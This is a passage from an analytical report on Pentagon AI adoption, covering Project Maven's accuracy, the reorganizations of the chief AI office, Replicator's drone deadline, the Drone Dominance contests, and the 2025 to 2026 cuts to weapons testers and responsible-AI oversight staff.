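The best-known measure of Maven's accuracy comes from evaluations in the 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks.

Maven's performance also depended heavily on the surroundings. Snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered it, and its accuracy could drop below 30 percent in deserts such as those of western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. An average of 60 percent would therefore have been a poor guide for a commander in any particular place.

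The article does not specify the objects, the number of images or the time the analysts had, so the cause of the large gap is unclear. The comparison also measures the machine and the analysts separately, although they are meant to work together. Analysts who examine each suggestion independently might do better than 84 percent, since the software sometimes finds things people miss, but those who approve suggestions at a glance could do worse than analysts without the software.

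These figures are old, and the algorithms have probably changed a good deal since. War on the Rocks called them the most recent public test data and noted that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed. Meanwhile, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. An error rate that a unit could accept in 2017 produces far more mistakes at that volume, unless human checking has kept up.

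### A central office without a clear job

Maven grew up under the Pentagon's intelligence officials. The office that was supposed to coordinate AI across the department had a harder time.

In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer and told it to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. Shanahan became its first director. Its early missions, which few in the services would have contested, included disaster relief, troops' health and predicting when equipment would need repair.

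In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced the center with the chief AI office, which combined the center with three other bodies that handled data and software. The office reported directly to her, and the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that she intended this higher rank to give it more influence. It began work in February 2022 and was supposed to have a charter by that June.

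Two years after that date, the charter was still a draft. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the office's role was not clearly defined to the rest of the department. More than 60 official documents still assigned responsibilities to the four bodies the office had absorbed, and the draft policies would have dealt with only six of those documents. The chief AI office and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both believed they had some responsibility for it. Officials blamed the delay on the coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

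The chief AI office disputed part of this, saying that it had been following written guidance for its strategy all along and that the department's siloed organizations were to blame for uneven adoption. The inspector general replied that he had no evidence for the claim about silos. He closed one recommendation after receiving the final guidance and left the other open until the charter and its accompanying policy came out.

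The inspector general worried mainly that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefit of AI, which supports the view that the bureaucracy is too slow. But an office with unclear authority is also badly placed to stop a service from fielding a system prematurely. The strategy the office was trying to carry out called for developers, users and testers to exchange information to make AI more stable and trustworthy.

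On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, writing in a memo that this would bring research and deployment closer together and speed delivery. Supporters called it a way to build an "innovation engine" that would carry AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Shanahan, by then retired, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". He was not a neutral judge because he had run the earlier center, but Congress had recently accepted a similar argument about the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. Senior officials had reportedly complained that reporting to the research under secretary limited the unit's influence, and Congress ordered it to report directly to the secretary.

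### Three services, three networks

The Pentagon's leaders want any sensor to be able to pass a target to any suitable weapon, regardless of which services own them. They call this goal Joint All-Domain Command and Control. For years it had no single program, and the Air Force, the Army and the Navy each started its own project.

The Air Force went first when, in 2018, it dropped plans to buy new planes to replace JSTARS, an aging aircraft that tracks ground vehicles by radar, and proposed a network of sensors instead. This became the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which the Air Force soon widened to connect forces from every service. The Air Force stood to gain a substitute for the old planes and a central role in directing joint battles.

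The Army's Project Convergence began with an exercise in the Arizona desert in 2020. The Army was developing missiles that outranged its own sensors, so it needed targeting data from satellites and other services' aircraft. A network would also help it claim a role in a war with China, much of which would be fought at sea and in the air. Army officials said the new software had cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds.

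In October 2020 Admiral Michael Gilday, the Navy's senior officer, ordered work on Project Overmatch, the Navy's own network, and ranked it behind only the new ballistic-missile submarines among the Navy's development priorities. The network was meant to let the Navy spread out its ships and still combine their fire, without relying on a system that the Air Force controlled. The Navy kept most of the details secret.

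Each project had to move data over unreliable radio links and translate it between different manufacturers' formats, so the services were paying to solve many of the same problems. The Army and Air Force recognized this in September 2020, when they agreed to work together for two years on common standards. Rivalry between the services was only part of the trouble, since the Air Force's own F-22 and F-35 fighters carry stealthy data links that cannot exchange data directly.

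In 2020 GAO found that the Air Force had no firm requirements or cost estimate for ABMS, had not analyzed whether it could afford the system, and had not fully settled which of its offices could make decisions. Congress then provided about half of the roughly $300 million the Air Force had requested for the next year. Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary in 2021, complained that the program had concentrated on demonstrations, and he demanded improvements that units could use. In 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not yet identified which existing systems would contribute to the joint network. In 2025 it found that the department still lacked a framework to guide investments in the network and track progress, and had no formal way to share lessons from the services' experiments.

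These findings only partly fit the theory of bureaucratic competition. The services hurried to stage impressive demonstrations, which help in a budget fight, but they were slow to give working networks to ordinary units. ABMS and Overmatch did not deliver their first products to users until 2023. The three networks are therefore poor evidence that rivalry pushes untested AI into the field, though they are better evidence that it wastes time and money.

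### Does competition produce better systems?

People who favor competition point out that the services fight under different conditions. A ship may lose its satellite link for days, and an artillery unit has to move soon after it fires, so a single network designed in Washington might suit neither. Running several projects also protects the Pentagon against one bad design. Huntington's example of the Polaris missile shows that a service seeking a larger share of the budget can produce something the country needs.

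That example applies poorly to networks. Polaris was valuable without having to exchange data with an Air Force missile, but a command network loses much of its value if it cannot connect to the others. Competition also requires someone to pick a winner. According to GAO, the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress, so it had no sound basis for deciding which service's approach worked best.

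The Maven Smart System is a better example of the benefits of competition. It came from an intelligence office and one Army corps, outside the three official projects, and competed with many digital maps the services already used. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force all joined the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In October 2021 several services and combatant commands connected their own software and equipment to Maven, and Probasco regards the result as a working version of the joint network the Pentagon had wanted for years. In October 2026 the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Its license had previously covered only certain units on one secret network.

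But Maven's success owed as much to protection by senior leaders as to competition. Robert Work gave the project money and political support, and Kurilla championed it at the corps and later at Central Command. The corps also invited the other services to help build the system instead of asking them to adopt a finished Army product.

At least 21 companies worked on the system, and the contractor that managed them could replace a weak algorithm with a better one, but the underlying platform is much harder to replace. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Manson, worried that Palantir had become so central that the department might struggle to hold it to account or switch to a rival. Manson said one person had told her that eventually "you've just got to pick a horse and ride it".

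## Replicator and its two-year deadline, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced that a new Pentagon initiative called Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in several domains, such as the air and the sea, within 18 to 24 months. Every service had to help meet this deadline, whereas Project Maven's 2017 deadline had applied to one small team and a few algorithms.

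The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon hoped to spread its firepower over many inexpensive machines. These would be harder to target, and an enemy might have to shoot them down with missiles that cost far more. Officials drew the idea from Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month.

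### Why Hicks announced a number and a date

Hicks later explained her reasons in *Move Fast and Scale*, a history she wrote with Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, and published in June 2026. The history begins with the services' long reluctance to buy drones. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator drones belonged in their future, and the Navy had turned a planned carrier-based strike drone into a refueling plane. Hicks expected the same organizations to delay or dilute a new drone effort if they knew about it in advance.

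She therefore developed the plan with a small group that for a while called it "The Thing". The services agreed to a charter under which the department would work on one urgent military gap at a time, in 18-month efforts, but the charter did not mention that drones would come first. The services' headquarters received her full speech the evening before she gave it. Once she had made the promise in public, they could not easily bargain it down. She also hoped the announcement would deter China and encourage companies to invest.

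The budget calendar largely determined the length of the deadline. Hicks saw the plan for fiscal year 2025 as the administration's last good chance to put money for autonomy throughout the defense budget, and she thought Congress would want to see progress before that year began in October 2024. Her advisers looked for a goal the department could reach in about 24 months, mostly by building more of what it was already funding. China's military growth was a reason to hurry, and Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had asked for autonomous systems. But Hicks and Sherman give no military reason for choosing August 2025 over a date six months later.

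Outsiders could not check the target because the Pentagon classified the exact number, and even some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts did not know it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The public goal also set a quantity of machines but no standard for their reliability. The Pentagon's later AI targets, which include user counts and a 30-day limit for deploying new models, have the same weakness.

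### Choosing systems in three months

Hicks announced Replicator before anyone had chosen what to buy. In late September 2023 she and Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, convened the department's senior leaders to begin. The services would nominate systems, the combatant commands would say which needs those systems met, and the Defense Innovation Unit would coordinate the work.

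Checking a need and matching a system to it usually takes one to two years, because each office waits for the previous one to finish. Replicator's officials had until December to do both. They held secure calls on which a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service could confirm a requirement together. Meanwhile, others estimated how many units each factory could make and at what price, and looked for existing contracts the department could use. Hicks has said that Replicator overlapped the paperwork and not the engineering, unlike the malpractice of building a fighter jet before its design is finished.

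At the September meeting, some service leaders asked to do more market research before choosing. One also wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with their service's other plans, which looks like an attempt to protect a budget. The request for research is harder to dismiss, given what later happened to some of the choices.

Hicks approved a first group of systems just before Christmas 2023. It included the Switchblade 600, a weapon that circles over an area until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. The Pentagon did not announce the group until May 2024, partly because it had to check the companies' cybersecurity and write rules on what to classify. The first deliveries followed within weeks.

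Hicks approved a second group in the summer of 2024. It put more emphasis on software to let different drones communicate and work together, and seven companies received that work. The nominating organizations had to pay for any additional hardware, which she hoped would make them take responsibility for it. By November 2024 more than 30 companies held Replicator contracts, and about three quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

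Aditi Kumar, the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command until early 2025, described two kinds of systems officials could choose in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a panel transcript. Some, such as the Switchblade, were already in the pipeline and only needed larger production runs, although she recalled that the Switchblade's maker was still producing it in single digits. Others were novel, and officials did not know whether they would work. Kumar acknowledged that funding the novel systems was risky after Hicks had promised thousands of systems in two years, because the money could have bought finished products.

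### Paying for it between budgets

Replicator began shortly before a new fiscal year, after the Pentagon had sent Congress its budget request for that year. In July 2023, Senate appropriators had also refused to give the department blanket authority to start programs mid-year and told it to make better use of its existing methods.

The Pentagon funded Replicator mainly through reprogramming, which means moving money that Congress approved for one purpose to another. Larger transfers need the consent of congressional committees. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million, mostly from programs that were not spending their funds on schedule. Instead of reviewing the request separately, Senate appropriators canceled the old funding and wrote the money into the defense bill passed in March 2024, which mentioned "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. The Defense Innovation Unit also received $983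 million that year for all its work. It could spend part of that on research, purchases or maintenance without the usual divisions between them, and it put some into autonomous systems.

The Pentagon expected Replicator to cost about $1 billion over two years. It requested $500 million for the second year, but Congress passed no regular defense appropriation for that year and largely froze spending at earlier levels. The plan had assumed a normal budget process, which failed in both years.

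Hicks and Sherman stress that they stayed within existing rules, but the Pentagon under her successors described Replicator as an example of how the department used to "go around the existing system", in a statement quoted in a follow-up article by The Washington Times (2025). Both descriptions are fair. The rules allowed the transfers, but few programs could expect a deputy secretary to follow them in weekly reports and negotiate with Congress for them. This approach also weakened outside scrutiny. Some members of Congress said publicly or told Congressional Research Service analysts that they had trouble getting information, and the service warned that the lack of information could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analyzed the initiative.

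### How many systems arrived

T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator's first phase until about June 2025, gave the most useful public figure at the Brookings event on August 21, 2025. He said that by the time he left, his team had delivered hundreds of drones to units and put thousands more on contract. He considered this a win and "sort of mission accomplished".

The Congressional Research Service cites the same event as its source for finding that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems. The best-known claim of success and the best-known official finding of a shortfall both come from one man's remarks. His count stopped about two months before the deadline.

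Other evidence supports this conclusion but doesn't establish the number. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard student study based on 29 interviews, noted that the Defense Innovation Unit reported being on track in August 2025. The only public update the students could find was one official's reference to "hundreds" of Switchblades. The Washington Times, which interviewed a dozen people, also concluded that the Pentagon seemed to have missed its goal. Taipei Times (2025) and other outlets relayed a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the effort had fallen short.

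The Pentagon has not settled whether Replicator met its goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the program had made "enormous strides" toward fielding multiple thousands of systems. When the deadline came, a defense official described a successful transition to the services but would not discuss numbers or cost, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. Another official called Replicator a "prototype effort", a much smaller goal than the one Hicks had announced. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first group of systems met Indo-Pacific Command's needs, but the whole report is classified.

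Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by the end of August, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. Hicks had declared Replicator on track when she left office in January 2025, so she has an interest in leaving the question open. It seems likely that the Pentagon missed the deadline. The goal was to field thousands of drones, and those on order do not count toward it. The Pentagon would also have had good reason to announce that it had met such a prominent target.

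### What went wrong with the systems

The Journal's reporting is the main source on technical faults. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* relays its findings that some systems were unreliable and others cost too much or took too long to build in the quantities the Pentagon needed. The Journal reported that three of about a dozen systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to get software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack, and the military did not always know how to use the systems it received, according to UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*.

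Responsible Statecraft, whose publisher generally favors military restraint, adds that one Switchblade 600 costs well over $100,000, while Ukraine buys some attack drones for as little as $300. The comparison is harsh because the cheapest drones carry less and fly shorter distances. Still, the Pentagon could not afford to lose many Switchblades on a budget of $1 billion. At $100,000 each, the entire sum would have bought 10,000, leaving nothing for boats, software or training.

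According to Allen, an Army brigade commander told the Replicator office in May 2025 that its drones were among his most lethal weapons, though his brigade had owned no modern drones a year earlier. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. On the same panel, General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, defended this approach, arguing that troops should get a "60% solution" quickly because they would find out what worked.

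His argument is strongest for reconnaissance drones and for weapons that a soldier aims, since the user can usually see the fault and report it. It is weaker for software that coordinates many machines, because an operator may not know which one caused a problem. In a test off California in the summer of 2025, a software fault led autonomous boats to collide. The Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which also supplied software for Replicator. Kumar treated damaged boats as a normal part of testing, and this test served its purpose by exposing the fault.

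### How much the deadline was to blame

The deadline shortened the selection process. Officials made the first approvals about three months after the first meeting, although some service leaders wanted more research. A longer search might have revealed which prototypes were far from ready.

A public count of machines also encourages officials to put them ahead of the software that makes them useful. Kumar said thousands of pieces of hardware would not be much help to a commander trying to coordinate them, and she credited experts in her organization with insisting on software. But the Pentagon chose most of that software in the second round and announced the seven companies in November 2024, nine months before the deadline, which left them little time to make different manufacturers' drones work together.

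The unfinished systems are harder to blame on the deadline, because an official who cared only about the count would have bought proven drones rather than concepts. Replicator's leaders also wanted to build up new suppliers, and people who spoke to The Washington Times said the Defense Innovation Unit favored newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Kumar defended the mixture to the Journal, proposing to "scale what's scalable" and then look for other promising technology, according to a summary of the Journal's report by the radio station WJBC. Both aims made sense, but putting them under one deadline meant that the long-term projects would look like failures in August 2025.

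Hicks and Sherman cite Gates's program to buy armored vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan as an example of successful urgency. The Pentagon bought thousands of the vehicles quickly, and troops riding in them suffered about 75 percent fewer casualties than those in Humvees. But Congress's auditors credited the program with using only proven technology and keeping its requirements minimal. It also had an almost unlimited budget, while Replicator had a small one and bought some systems that were still in development.

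Other explanations for the shortfall have little to do with selection. People interviewed by The Washington Times mentioned slow contracting, rivalry between the Defense Innovation Unit and the services, and wildfires in California. One former official said the new administration treated Replicator as a very low priority in early 2025 because it was a Biden program. Another said the Defense Innovation Unit had to buy drones itself when the services reduced their purchases. Because the figures are classified, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

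Replicator is weak evidence on whether pressure puts poorly understood AI into use. The trouble was mostly that systems arrived late or not at all, and the software that would have given the drones the most autonomy lagged behind the hardware. Public accounts report no case in which operators lost control of a Replicator system, though secrecy makes that less reassuring. The Pentagon also took on less risk by fielding hundreds of drones instead of thousands.

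The case gives more support to people who think the Pentagon is too slow. Although Replicator had the deputy secretary's weekly attention and allies in Congress, it seems to have put only hundreds of drones into units in nearly two years. The services' behavior also fits the prediction that they resist technology that threatens established roles until someone above them insists. However, Allen said the Navy had already wanted a fleet of uncrewed vessels and used Replicator to get around obstacles to buying one.

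### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the drone contests

In the late summer of 2025 the Pentagon transferred Replicator's first phase to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. Marine Lieutenant General Francis Donovan became the group's director. The Journal reported that the group had less than two years to deliver. Kumar thought the move was natural, but some insiders feared that the other services would have less access to a program run by special forces. Replicator's second phase, begun in September 2024 to buy defenses against small drones, went to Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

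The public record does not show how many drones the group itself has delivered, partly because the Pentagon soon reorganized again. In July 2026 it put the group, the task force and the Defense Innovation Unit under a single manager for unmanned systems, Owen West. In October an assistant secretary said a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare within Special Operations Command would absorb the group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, relaying a Breaking Defense report. The Pentagon had asked for nearly $55 billion for the group's work, about 55 times Replicator's planned cost, and Congress had not yet approved the money.

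The combined organization has published some results. On November 4, 2026, the Pentagon said it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year, at a cost of about $782 million. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* breaks the total down into more than 24,000 defenses against drones, about 1,300 attack drones, and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The total is much larger than Replicator's, but most of the equipment serves a different purpose and all of it went to the Middle East. The figures do not show whether the Pentagon has since delivered what Hicks promised for the Pacific.

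The department has been more open about the numbers for Hegseth's Drone Dominance program, which aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly cheap ones that fly into their targets. Companies bring working drones to a contest called a Gauntlet, where military operators fly them. The department then places its orders. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the first contest led to orders for about 30,000 drones. After the second, the department planned to buy about 60,000 from the top performers.

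The contests fix one of Replicator's problems, since a company cannot win with only a concept. They also show how much a few months of competition can improve a product. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometers. In the second, operators flew 1,858 sorties in total. They tested only 11 of the 23 competing models at long distance, and all 11 reached 15 kilometers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the program, reported these results.

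Range and strike performance are easier to test than autonomy. Harper's report gives no figures for how well the drones recognized targets or coordinated with one another. The total of 90,000 drones ordered or planned is evidence that the Pentagon can now buy small weapons quickly, but it is a poor measure of how much AI the department has put into use. When Harper wrote, the department still had many more drones to buy through two more full contests and a smaller one for drones that drop bombs.

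Hegseth went further on September 30, 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous systems across the military. The Pentagon wants to establish it by October 1, 2027, and needs legislation to do so (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt, led by West and a Navy SEAL, is to bring soldiers and engineers together and move buying decisions closer to front-line units. This is another public target date, but for creating an organization rather than delivering a number of weapons.

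The software that Replicator lacked remains unfinished. In November 2026, Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quoted a Pentagon statement about a program to let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the program it describes, a competition that began in January 2026, matches the gap the Journal had found. The Pentagon had not yet announced the results. If the software works, one person could direct far more machines than anyone could check individually, and the department will have many thousands of drones ready to connect to it. Replicator's delays limited the exposure to loss of control, which would then depend on how well the Pentagon tests the software before units use it.

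## Fewer testers and AI overseers, 2025 to 2026

Software that lets one person direct many drones needs testing by people who gain nothing from delivering it. The operational test office does this for the largest weapons programs. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. It made the office answer to both the defense secretary and Congress. The Senate backed the idea by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

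In May 2025, three months before Replicator's deadline, Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts by three quarters. In the chief AI office, a much smaller team that promotes safe practice in AI projects had seven of its ten posts vacant by early 2026.

### The May 2025 order

Hegseth's order of May 27, 2025 limited the test office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, Military Times reported. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Civilians who lost their posts and the office's senior executives went on administrative leave. All contractor support had to end within seven days, and the office could ask the deputy secretary to restore some of it only after 60 days. Hegseth also replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade,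 who had been the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation.

Published accounts of the cut differ because some count authorized posts and others count people on staff. GAO counted authorized civilian posts, which the order cut by 76 percent, from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. A defense official counted 94 people on staff, 82 civilians and 12 military members. The order allowed 46 people, so by that count the office lost about half its staff. The two counts of civilians on staff differ by 24, perhaps partly because GAO included administrative staff and the official may not have.

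Hegseth estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. That would be over $3 million for each of the 96 abolished posts, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending. One of the main contractors was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied analysts and managed the department's raw test data.

The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, until a stopgap spending law paused layoffs across the government in November. It had already begun to recover by then, reaching 45 civilian posts in September, as Military Times (2026) reported. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records the same total in January 2026 and breaks the posts down by area:

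| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89 posts, not 126, and the table does not account for the other 37, so it shows where the cuts fell more reliably than their overall size. The office rebuilt its cyber team almost completely, while land warfare, previously the largest area, kept about a quarter of its posts. The reorganization also abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense and another for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, the second was the natural place to work out how to test AI.

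### What the remaining testers can cover

The test office oversaw between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. That number then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year.

GAO found that some programs left the list because they had finished testing or merged with others. The Pentagon had canceled some, and the office had decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. Programs finish testing, merge or get canceled every year, but the list had stayed about the same size because new programs replaced them. The fall of 92 suggests that the office dropped more programs by choice than before, or added fewer. The totals don't show how much of the fall was due to the layoffs, and the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 asked him how much was.

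The office had fewer programs to oversee, but its staff shrank by a larger proportion. Before the order it had about 2.5 programs for each filled civilian post, and in January 2026 it had about 3.8 for each authorized one. Not everyone in the office oversees programs, so these ratios show only the direction of the change in workload. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They pointed to a gap in electronic warfare. That gap matters for drones that rely on AI when an enemy jams them.

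For about two months after the order, the remaining staff, who were taking over their former colleagues' programs, could not access the test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

Coverage is thinnest among middle-tier programs. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110, and the services' own testers were the main check on the rest. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programs. The law that sets out the office's duties does not mention the middle tier, so the office has no formal mandate to cover it. GAO suggested that Congress consider adding one.

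The figure of 15 is reported without a comparable count from before May 2025, so it cannot be used to measure the damage from the layoffs. The middle tier may already have been poorly covered, in which case the order made an existing gap harder to close.

GAO reported that the losses increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. It did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts. The warning rests largely on what GAO heard from action officers, who have an interest in showing that their office is too small. But GAO's own staffing figures support their account of the workload, and a weapon that missed a test in late 2025 might not see heavy use for years. Fewer testers also means fewer people to notice and record faults, so a short list of known failures would not be reassuring.

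Outsiders also have less information. In the 2026 spending law, Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. By July 31 the office's unclassified annual reports, which describe test results for major weapons, had disappeared from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. In their letter, the lawmakers call this an apparent attempt to avoid disclosure, but the removal alone does not establish the motive.

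The list covers ships, aircraft and missiles of every kind, so these numbers do not show how much AI testing the Pentagon lost. The office may have had little ability to test general-purpose models to begin with. War on the Rocks notes that the office has not adapted its methods to models that developers update every few months. An operational test covers one version, and a language model's supplier may have replaced that version before the report is finished.

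### The 2022 plan for responsible AI

Much of the AI the Pentagon uses is not a major weapon and would never have come before the operational test office. In February 2026, officials of the chief AI office said the department had 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). Those uses fall under a looser set of rules that the Pentagon calls responsible AI.

The rules began with five ethical principles in February 2020. Under one of them, that AI should be "governable", engineers should make sure that people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off, which bears directly on loss of control. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets", which covered oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use, among other things. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned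 each to an office. The chief AI office writes the guidance and supplies tools. The services and defense agencies do most of the work and must find the staff and money for it themselves.

The Pentagon argued that this plan would speed up the adoption of AI rather than slow it, because people hesitate to use AI they do not trust and evidence of reliability would build that trust.

By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 efforts, according to the audit, as reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). This count is a crude measure of progress because it gives an appointment the same weight as a working method for testing a model. One of the first efforts the services and agencies completed was naming or hiring people to lead the others. Finishing all 64 would not prove that any particular system was safe.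 A separate 2023 strategy has the same weakness because it lets each part of the department proceed based on its own assessment of its maturity.

GAO came closer to actual projects by questioning officials on 10 of them, including tools for recognizing targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the answers:

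- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The first answer is mildly encouraging, because a team that has found a risk has at least looked for one. The third is the most worrying, because a model's accuracy can fall when the surroundings change, as Maven's did, and a commander cannot correct or withdraw a system if nobody is watching how it performs. But 10 projects out of 378 are too few to represent the department. Some of the 10 were at an early stage and might reasonably not have had a monitoring plan yet, and most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets.

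Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. A team can therefore ignore them without breaking a rule, but it has to explain a missed delivery date to its funders.

In 2023 the Pentagon approved 10 posts for its Responsible AI Division, which was meant to help such teams, but it had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the chief AI office was restructuring after its transfer to the under secretary for research. War on the Rocks reported that the division began to build clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a federal buyout program and the order to return to the office. The department relies heavily on benchmarks provided by vendors instead of its own tests.

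The division also runs a council where the services and agencies compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into difficulties during the gap that the council might have helped with. Meetings have resumed, but the council has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

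This lapse began before Hegseth took office, so the 2025 staff cuts do not explain it. Officials said they had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. That is a milder form of the pressure to adopt AI, in which a few people put off routine oversight to deal with the newest technology. The lapse also resembles the chief AI office's trouble finishing its own charter, which nobody has blamed on haste.

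The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22, eight days after the audit came out. GAO also asked Congress to order the department to act on older recommendations, such as one to decide which organizations are responsible for which AI activities. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon had plenty of senior officials but too little clarity about who was responsible for what.

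The chief AI office may have since changed its name. A press release in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a Department of War Super Intelligence Office that supports the Maven Smart System and aims to deliver tools "at speed and scale". If this is the same office, it inherits the vacancies and the unfinished plan.

### Careers and rank

GAO's auditors counted posts, programs and plans. They did not set out to study why a manager might cut a test short or a tester might keep quiet. Explanations for such behavior are based on how the jobs work and on what a few insiders have admitted.

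A military officer who manages a program usually moves to another post within a few years, often before troops have used the system in large numbers. If the officer delivers on time or secures next year's funding, superiors can see that when they next consider promotions. The officer's successor has to deal with any fault that appears later. Civilian managers may stay longer, but they too need to show progress before each budget decision.

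The V-22 manager who put a funding deadline ahead of finishing the tests supports this account, as does Hawley's complaint that program offices judge themselves by schedule and money. But both examples come from older programs, and neither shows how much weight promotion boards give to delivery dates. Managers also have reasons to want good tests, because a weapon that fails in public can end the program and damage the careers of the people who run it, as the Army learned with the Sergeant York.

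A service's own testers work outside the program office, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon, and that service decides where they work next. Everyone notices the delay when a tester objects. If the objection is right and engineers fix the fault, no accident happens to show that the tester was right. Congress set up the operational test office partly to make some testers independent of the services, but the May 2025 order sent the office's civilians who were service employees back to their services.

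The security official who signs an authority to operate has the opposite incentive, to wait, and a single authorization takes 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. A piece of software might therefore spend a year waiting for a security signature and then get very little testing of whether it does its job.

Rank affects whether anyone listens to an objection. The operational test office's deputy directors used to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career civil servants, which put them roughly level with a two-star general. The 2025 order removed these deputies. Staff one civilian grade lower took on their work while still assessing their own programs, and without supervisory authority. Someone doing a deputy's work who thinks a test plan is inadequate may now have to tell a general so while holding the equivalent of a colonel's rank.

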